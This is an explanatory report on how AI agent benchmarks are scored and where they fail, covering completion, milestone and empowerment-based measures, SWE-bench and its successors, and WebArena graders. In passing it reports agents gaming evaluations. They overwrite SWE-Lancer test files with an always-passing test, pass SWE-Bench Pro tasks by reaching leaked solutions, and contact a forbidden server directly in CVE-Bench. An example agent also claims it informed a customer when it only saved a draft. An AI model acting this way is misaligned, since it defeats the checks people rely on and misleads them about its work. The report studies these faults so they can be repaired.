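# Evaluating AI agents with and without goals: completion scores, milestone scores and goal-agnostic measures

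## What an agent benchmark consists of, and three ways to score a run

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in an environment over many steps. An agent might, for example, open a web page, read it, click something, read the next page, and continue until it marks the job as finished or runs out of steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Agents now repair software, handle customer requests and operate desktop programs, and anyone who builds or buys one needs a way to measure how good it is.

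Agents are usually evaluated with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Many older tests of language models were easy to score because they used multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be checked against a key. An agent's output is less constrained. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists text, code and file edits among the things a benchmark has to grade, and the benchmark's designers must decide in advance what counts as success for each. Most benchmarks give the agent a goal and then score whether it finished (a completion score) or how many intermediate results it reached (a milestone score). A newer proposal, the goal-agnostic score, leaves the goal out of the scoring and measures how much the agent's actions affect what happens next.

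### The parts of an evaluation

Agent benchmarks use different terms for the same result. *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 blog post on agent evaluation, points out that a success appears as a "resolved" flag in SWE-bench (repairing code), a "success" field in AppWorld (tasks across several apps) and a reward of 1 in τ-bench (customer service). The benchmarks' parts are much the same, though, so an invented example is enough to show them.

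Suppose the agent works for an online lamp shop. The *environment* is a working copy of the shop's staff website, with a database behind it. The *initial state* is the database's contents when the run begins. These include two orders from a customer named Dana Reyes, number 1047 for a desk lamp and number 1052 for light bulbs, both addressed to 12 Elm Street. The *goal* is an instruction to find the desk lamp order, change its address to 21 Elm Street, and write to the customer about the change. The agent sees *observations*, which here are the pages the website displays, as text or screenshots, but never the database.

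The agent has two parts of its own: the model, and the *scaffold*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is explicit that an evaluation measures the two working together. Sometimes the scaffold matters less than one might expect. *Ready For General Agents?* compares two scaffolds around the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, on SWE-bench. The larger one has about thirty times as much code and scored 67% against 65%, at roughly $2.50 per task against $0.37. In other cases the surroundings of the model matter a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and then 95% after staff fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and gave it a less restrictive scaffold. (They changed these things together, so it's hard to tell how much of the jump to credit to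 the scaffold.)

The *trajectory* is the record of one run, observations and actions in order. Here is what the agent does in the lamp shop:

1. It searches the order list for "Reyes". Two orders come up.
2. It opens order 1047.
3. It changes the address to 21 Elm Street and saves.
4. It opens the message form, writes a polite note to the customer, and clicks "Save draft" instead of "Send".
5. It reports that it has corrected the address and informed the customer.

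The *grader* is the code, person or model that decides whether a run earns credit. Code costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it tends to reject valid answers that its writer did not foresee. A language model handles varied answers better, but somebody has to check its verdicts against human ones. People are the most trustworthy graders and the slowest. Step 5 shows why a grader should not rely on the agent's own claims. Anthropic makes the same point with an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

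Finally, the benchmark's operators combine the grades into an *aggregate score*, normally an average over tasks. Because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, they often run each task several times and must then choose what to report. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The first figure suits a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, while the second suits the lamp shop, which needs the agent to succeed every time.

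### Three scores from the same run

The first way to score a run is by completion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the task success rate as the fraction of tasks in which the agent reaches the goal state, which a deterministic program typically verifies. For the lamp shop, a person would have to specify the correct final records: order 1047 has the address 21 Elm Street, and the sent folder contains a message to Dana Reyes. A careful author would also require every other order to be unchanged. The message is still a draft, so the run scores 0, the same score as an agent that never found the order list.

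A check on the final state also doesn't test how the agent got there. If shop policy required staff to verify a customer's identity before changing an address, an agent that skipped the verification would still pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". It may be common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the correct end state but broke procedure.

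For a milestone score, the author must also choose which intermediate results earn credit, write a check for each, and decide how much each counts. Suppose three results count equally: the agent opened the right order, the address is correct, and the message was sent. The run achieved two of them, so it scores 2/3. This is the simplest kind of milestone score, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) also defines an agent's progress as the proportion of subgoals achieved. Opening an order doesn't change the database, so the grader now needs the trajectory as well as the final records. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which scores agents operating a desktop computer, gives the whole trajectory to a language model, which must identify the subgoal each step served and judge whether the step completed it. The task score is the percentage of subgoals completed.

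The choice between these two scores can change which agent looks better. Suppose that, on ten tasks like this one, agent A finishes four and reaches no milestones on the other six, while agent B finishes three and reaches two-thirds of the milestones on the other seven. A has the higher completion score, 40% to 30%, but B has the higher milestone score, 77% to 40%. Anthropic recommends partial credit for roughly this reason, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Anthropic also warns against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. For example, a milestone worded as "searched the order list" would penalise an agent that reached order 1047 through the customer's profile page.

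Computing the goal-agnostic score takes more than one run. The main proposal uses empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about future states. It is estimated from a large set of triples of what the agent saw, what it did, and what it saw some steps later. The trajectory above supplies a handful of these. At step 2, the agent sees a page with two orders on it. If across many runs it opens each order half the time, and the later pages always belong to the order it opened, then knowing the action identifies which of two equally likely outcomes follows, which is one bit of information. If the agent instead clicks a dead link, and the same page comes back whatever it does, the action carries no information.

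This calculation doesn't use the correct address. If the agent had typed 12 Oak Street by mistake, the later pages would have shown 12 Oak Street, and its action would have been just as closely connected to the result. Saving a draft also counts as an effect on the environment. If the agent opened order 1047 every time it saw that page, its action there would carry zero bits, because an observer could already have predicted it. A score like this measures the range of things an agent can bring about, so it doesn't show whether Dana Reyes gets her lamp.

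A goal-agnostic measure can be used without writing down the correct final records or a list of milestones. Someone still has to build the environment, such as a shop, and the agent still needs a reason to act in it.

### Where the goal-agnostic proposal comes from

The proposal comes from *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), first posted in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper describes existing agent benchmarks as relying on handcrafted completion or milestone metrics, and criticises them on two grounds: designing tasks at scale takes a lot of human labour, and evaluators who look only at a few end goals may fail to notice an agent that pursues something else or has picked up an ability nobody thought to test. The paper's plain-language summary compares the proposed measure to assessing an athlete's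 versatility rather than their performance in a single sport.

In this report, "goal-agnostic" describes the measure, not the agent. The *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", an online essay about AI safety, applies the term to AI systems that have no unconditional preferences about the outside world.

The complaint about labour is fair but easy to overstate, because Song and colleagues still used tasks. They gave their agents goals to get varied behaviour, but left those goals out of the empowerment calculation. WebArena, an existing benchmark of web-browsing tasks, did not yield enough trajectories for their method, so they had a language model write additional goals. This takes much less work than writing goals with verified answers. They present empowerment as a complement to task-success measures, not a replacement.

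### Two ways a benchmark can be invalid

A precise score can still be wrong about the agent. Zhu and colleagues separate two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade indicates success. Task validity fails if an agent can solve the task without the ability, or has the ability but can't solve the task. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes an unsuccessful run or fails a successful one.

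In the lamp shop, task validity fails if an earlier run left the corrected address in the database, so that half the work is already done. It also fails if the message form is broken and no agent could succeed. Outcome validity fails if the grader rejects "21 Elm St." because it accepts only "Street" (a false fail), or if it passes an agent that changed both addresses because it doesn't check order 1052 (a false pass).

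The best-known real case comes from τ-bench. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. But an agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of those tasks. It scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. It's not entirely clear whether the fault lies in the tasks or in the grading. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate poor task validity, and later list it as a violation of two outcome checks because an unchanged database is too trivial to grade against. Both descriptions seem right, and the score was inflated either way.

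(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Both descriptions fit, and the score was inflated either way.")

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Ten items concern the task, such as whether the builders clear leftover data between runs and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. A second group depends on the grading method. For example, a grader that compares database states should accept every state a successful agent could produce, and should also check records that should not have changed. Thirteen more cover reporting, such as statistical significance and comparison with simple baselines.

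They then applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The worst case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. An agent could score 100% on it without doing any of the work by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

They found and fixed such faults in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one attack, the agent uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause, then times the response. The grader gave credit whenever SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Another attack required the agent to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers became suspicious, and they found that an agent could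 contact the server itself. Success rates fell by 10% after they blocked direct contact.

More recent evidence suggests that benchmarks also fail runs they shouldn't. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two language models and two groups of human reviewers to re-examine 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. It judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of the runs, and the task was broken in 4.7%. In one broken task, an agent looking for a restaurant met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. The audit sampled only failures, so it doesn't estimate the rate of false passes.

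Some benchmark builders now apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that its agents cannot reach the held-out test data, that a separate agent computes the scores, and that its main gap is the lack of a human-researcher baseline. There is no settled standard for judging such self-assessments. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

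Adding more graders does not by itself repair validity. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, borrows the idea of construct validity from psychology, meaning whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. If several graders see the same distorted input, even perfect agreement shows only that they share the distortion. In the lamp shop, three graders who all see the agent's closing report but don't open the sent-messages folder will agree that the agent informed the customer, whether or not it did.

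A goal-agnostic score must also have construct validity. It has no answer key for a grader to get wrong, but it doesn't measure task success either, so its definition doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring agent is capable. Song and colleagues therefore treat the link between empowerment and capability as a hypothesis, and check it by comparing agents' empowerment with the rewards the same agents earn on ordinary tasks.

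## Software engineering: grading a code change by running tests

Software is a convenient place to test agents because programmers already write automatic checks for their own code. A *unit test* is a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and fails if the result is wrong. Large projects keep thousands of these and rerun them after every change, so benchmark builders can reuse them to grade an agent's work without reading the code. The best-known benchmarks of this kind are SWE-bench (2023) and its successors. Each successor was built to address faults in the one before, mostly concerning what a passing or failing test proves.

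### How a merged fix becomes a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Users report faults in the code by filing *issues*. A programmer with a fix submits a *pull request*, which proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing and everything installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks.

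OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The contributor who fixed the bug added a test that checks whether `kernS` returns the right expression for the same text. The test fails on the old code, because the function crashes, and passes on the fixed code. To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders restore the code to its state just before the fix. The agent gets that code and the user's report, but not the contributor's fix (the *gold patch*) or the test. It answers with a *patch*, a file listing the lines to change.

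The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the real fix, so they check that the fault is gone. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the real fix, so they check that the rest of the program still works. The agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks the agent resolves.

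The share of tests passed would be a very poor substitute for this all-or-nothing rule. Most SWE-bench tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, while the median number of pass-to-pass tests is 51. On a task with those numbers, a patch that changes nothing passes 51 of 52 tests, or 98%. A patch that fixes the crash but breaks the way SymPy reads other expressions should also fail, because it would do users more harm than good. The drawback of the rule is that a single bad test is enough to fail a correct patch, and this causes many of the later problems.

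In the first tests, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model had to write its patch from those instead of working as an agent. With one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the tasks. Better scaffolds raised scores considerably. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

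### Screening the tasks by hand

Some of the remaining failures were caused by unfair tests. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` setting. An agent that made the setting work would fail, because the hidden test required a warning that `copy` was being phased out, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

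OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for such problems in 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the tasks that passed in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

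With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original. Removing hard tasks would not fully explain the increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

SWE-bench Verified became the usual measure of coding agents, and by early 2026 the best reported score was 80.9%. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses 166 usable runs from the benchmark's public records, submitted up to September 2026. Their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%, and 27 tasks were not solved by any run.

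### Correct fixes that fail

As progress slowed, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, even though all 138 had passed the 2024 screening.

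The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforces details of one particular solution. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, a user opened an issue asking for the diagram generator to take account of Python's type hints. The contributor who made the change wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although that name does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name gets an import error before any test of the diagrams runs.

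Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems with the same function, but the task's description covers only the last of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not check may contain faults too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 by giving two language models each task's description and tests and asking whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 23% of the tasks. In one of these, a date field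 in the web framework Django crashed if someone entered an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.

The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, against 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might just be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the rejected patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% then passed. The 61% probably includes some wrong patches, because 29% of failed patches also passed when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. If all of the 61% were correct, the top submissions would each gain between 7 and 12 percentage points.

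### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI's February audit also found *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the benchmark's problems or solutions during training. This was always a risk because the tasks come from public code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing results on issues resolved before and after the start of that year. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, a small difference that they found encouraging.

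The evidence in 2026 was more direct. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for valid usernames in a Django fix and the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from a file that another fix had changed.

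Contamination matters most where the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet a requirement missing from the task description. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly ask for. During the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

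OpenAI's examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of a model's score comes from memory. Still, if most of the remaining tasks are unfair, a model whose score rises from 80% to 85% may just have remembered more. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Tests can also be too weak. The contributor of a pull request writes tests to confirm that one fix works, without trying to catch every mistake another programmer might make. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and tried to write stronger tests. First, a language model wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. Then it produced deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and wrote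 more tests to catch them.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one Django task, agents had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so a password stored as a number has to be converted. The original tests try only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

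It's debatable whether this is an error or an unstated requirement of the kind OpenAI complained about. A numeric password would cause a real crash, so calling the patches wrong seems fair, but another reviewer could consider a test that checks for this too strict. After inspecting all 500 tasks by hand, Yu and colleagues found that some of their own new tests were too strict and corrected them in 53 tasks. Even without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 15% of the patches.

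Further support comes from SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a working program showed that it had broken something. By this standard, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong. The patches came from a fairly small model, so the rate for leading agents could well be lower. The paper also found that 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that the model never solves is therefore more likely to be faulty than merely hard, at least for a model of this size.

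The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because they fall on different tasks and affect some agents more than others. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower the top 30 scores by 15 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's corrections would raise them by 7 to 12. Under the stronger tests, all 30 agents changed position on the leaderboard.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

Maintainers may reject a patch that fixes the fault if its code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only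 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the models' results to count 68% as full marks.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. They rejected some for style. In other cases, they found that the patch broke other code or did not solve the original problem, which adds to the evidence for false passes.

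The comparison with human programmers is not quite fair, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a person would normally revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. METR suggests that better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents. METR also saw signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that result depends on which models are included.

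METR found false fails to be rarer than Aggarwal and Hu did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small, and maintainers may share the original contributor's preferences more often than an outsider would, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the larger estimates.

### SWE-Bench Pro

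*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) addresses several of these complaints. Its tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need changes to only one or two lines. Each SWE-Bench Pro task requires changing at least ten lines, and the average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in several programming languages. Anyone can download 731 of them, another 858 are secret, and the remaining 276 come from private code that the company Scale AI bought from startups.

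To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which oblige people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. To prevent false fails, they added to each description a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and the names of any functions or classes that the tests expect. With these additions, the description of the pylint task would have named `get_annotation`.

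Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best initial score on the public tasks, 43.6%. Models did much worse on the startups' private code. GPT-5 fell from 41.8% to 15.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.7% to 9.1%. The private code may be harder to work with, or the models may have benefited from knowing the public projects. We can't tell which from the scores alone. OpenAI's February audit found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

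The tests were a bigger problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these by reading the code and running the tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

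Some tests were too strict and some too weak, while some descriptions left out requirements or misled the agent. OpenAI traces much of this to the source material. Contributors and maintainers settle many details in conversation, so an issue, the merged code and its tests often don't form a self-contained problem. The extra requirements evidently did not solve this, since Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the public Pro tasks as overly strict, a higher share than on SWE-bench Verified.

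### How the builders repaired it

Scale AI published a repaired version in October 2026, together with the AI company Reflection. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, began with an automated check that sent 387 of the 731 public tasks to engineers for revision. The later and more careful part of the process went like this:

1. AI agents searched for remaining faults. One compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference fix. Separately, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. Together these audits flagged 200 tasks. The trial runs caught 39 that the comparison had missed, because an unfair test can go unnoticed until a strong agent submits a sensible patch and fails.
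2. Twenty-three software engineers reviewed every flag, which took 404 hours. Their rule was that if a hidden test checks some behaviour that the reference fix adds, the instruction must mention the behaviour without giving away how to implement it. They corrected instructions that broke this rule. They did not alter tests to suit an instruction, and they set aside tasks whose tests were at fault.
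3. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, solved the task using only the corrected instruction. The correction went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.
4. The builders closed the network. During a run the agent can reach its own model and nothing else on the internet, so it can't look up the published fix.
5. The grader applies the agent's patch in a clean *container*, a fresh and isolated copy of the software environment, and runs the tests there. Anything else that the agent changed in its own workspace has no effect on the grade.

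The network is closed and the container is clean because some agents had been passing tasks by cheating. Dan and colleagues cite a parallel repair by another group, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking access to leaked solutions turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

A final review led to edits in another 340 tasks. In total, the builders repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They sorted the faults as follows:

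| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment decides the result | False fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction never mentions | False fail | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change | False pass | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | False fail | 10 | 5 |
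| Other | Varied | 15 | 6 |

One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. The original instruction implied that an application with an unreadable name should appear as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No system had solved the task in the builders' earlier runs. After the builders repaired the instruction by adding that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems they tried succeeded.

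The last check is that each task's reference fix passes its tests and an empty patch fails them. A do-nothing agent, which scored 38% on τ-bench's airline section, would therefore score zero here.

### What the repaired scores mean

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, failing four. The weakest of the eleven systems in the paper, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also selected a "Hard" split of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on this split range from 52.9% to 98.0%, which can make differences between systems easier to see than on the full set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. The split still doesn't separate the top four systems, and it has so few tasks that each task changes a system's score by about two percentage points.

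For two of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested this way, changing the scaffold had more effect on the number of tokens used (the units of text a model processes) than on accuracy. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another, while its score changed by less than two points. The third model's score varied more with the scaffold: Inkling scored from 84.1% to 91.6%.

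There are two reasons for some caution about the 99.4% figure. The public fixes are older than the models, so the models may have learned them in training, and closing the network doesn't remove that knowledge. The audit's trial runs also used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the builders were more likely to notice faults that blocked those models than faults that blocked others. This could favour the two models slightly, though the engineers reviewed the flags independently.

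False passes are the more serious concern. The engineers wrote almost no new tests and discarded only 33 tasks because their existing tests were too weak. OpenAI's human reviewers had named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the original 731 tasks, or about 69. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by 16 points on average. Those agents were older and worked on the unrepaired version, so the same drop wouldn't necessarily occur now. But V2 did far more to stop the grader rejecting good patches than to stop it accepting bad ones, and nobody has yet published an equally thorough check of the patches that pass.

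A newer benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (released October 27, 2026), tries to grade code changes more as a maintainer would. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for whether they would merge a change, covering its design as well as its correctness. A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Astra solves 96.9% of the V2 tasks, but the gap between its two scores doesn't measure how many of its passing patches a maintainer would reject, because the tasks are different and the 42.8% includes partial credit. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

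## Web navigation: grading answers, site records and action logs

SWE-bench collects its tasks together with tests that programmers had already written. Websites rarely come with a check for whether a visitor found the right order or posted in the right forum, so web benchmark developers have to write a grader for each task. The grader can check the agent's answer, the site's records, the log of the agent's actions, or a combination of these.

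### How a web task runs

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Song and colleagues later used in their study of empowerment. It includes an online shop, the shop's staff website, a discussion forum and a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, all built from open-source software and filled with data from real sites. It also has a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Researchers host all of this on their own machines and can reset it to a fixed starting state.

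A run begins with the browser logged in to a prepared account, which has its own permissions and history. The agent receives an instruction and then, at each step, the page's address, the open tabs and the page itself. It may see the page as a screenshot or as an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of the page's useful elements, like the one browsers give screen readers. Each element in the outline has a number, so the agent can press an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582 by replying `click [1582]`. It can also type, scroll, switch tabs or go to an address. The run ends when the agent gives an answer, stops, or reaches a step limit, which ranges from 15 to 50 actions in the studies of self-hosted sites below.

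WebArena has 812 tasks, made by filling in 241 templates. Some require the agent to find information, some to reach a certain page, and others to change something on a site.

### What WebArena's graders check

Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalises an agent that finds another valid route. Zhou and colleagues grade the result instead. For questions, they compare the agent's answer with a stored one in one of three ways:

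- *Exact match* requires the same text. The customer with the most cancellations is "Samantha Jones", and no other answer earns credit.
- *Inclusion* requires certain text to appear somewhere in the answer, such as a customer's name and email address.
- *Fuzzy match* has GPT-4 judge whether two answers mean the same thing, so that "2 hour 58 minutes" can match "2h58min".

For the other tasks, a program inspects the site. One task tells the agent to post a question about whether the user needs a car in NYC. The program opens the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" (the New York forum) and that its text contains "a car in NYC". It accepts the post however the agent created it, but the text check is crude. It would pass "I just sold a car in NYC" and fail "Do I need a car in New York?"

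A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a shop's phone number when the site doesn't list it, and the correct answer is "N/A". When GPT-4 was instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, its score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, the best result in the original paper. Computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of the tasks. Half of their failures came from slips such as giving a distance instead of a time.

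### Errors in the graders, and the repairs

Other researchers soon found faults. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a forum task whose grader opened the wrong page, and other graders that rejected answers for being more complete than the stored one. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports corrections to 71 tasks, including one whose stored answer was 24 orders when the shop's data showed 21. *WebChoreArena* (2025) looks at the 684 tasks that don't involve the map. Three agents had all failed 229 of them, and the paper estimates that about 134 of those 229 had a faulty task description, answer or grader. That is 20% of the 684, so an agent could not be expected to score much above 80%. The highest WebArena score listed by the company Steel.dev is 74.3%, from February 2026, which leaves little room for improvement if that agent ran the uncorrected tasks.

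The graders also distorted comparisons between agents. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.8% by the rules and 55.1% by the experts. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%).

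Similar errors affect newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task selection from WebArena in four set-ups, then reviewed the failed runs by hand. They found that the grader had wrongly failed 9 to 14 runs in each set-up, and correcting these errors raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In one comparison, the agent's passes fell from 49 to 43 when the step limit was raised from 15 to 25. After the review the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from grading errors. The review could only raise scores because it left out runs that had passed, and those can be misgraded too. In Lù and colleagues' study, experts judged about a fifth of the WebArena runs that passed the rules to be failures.

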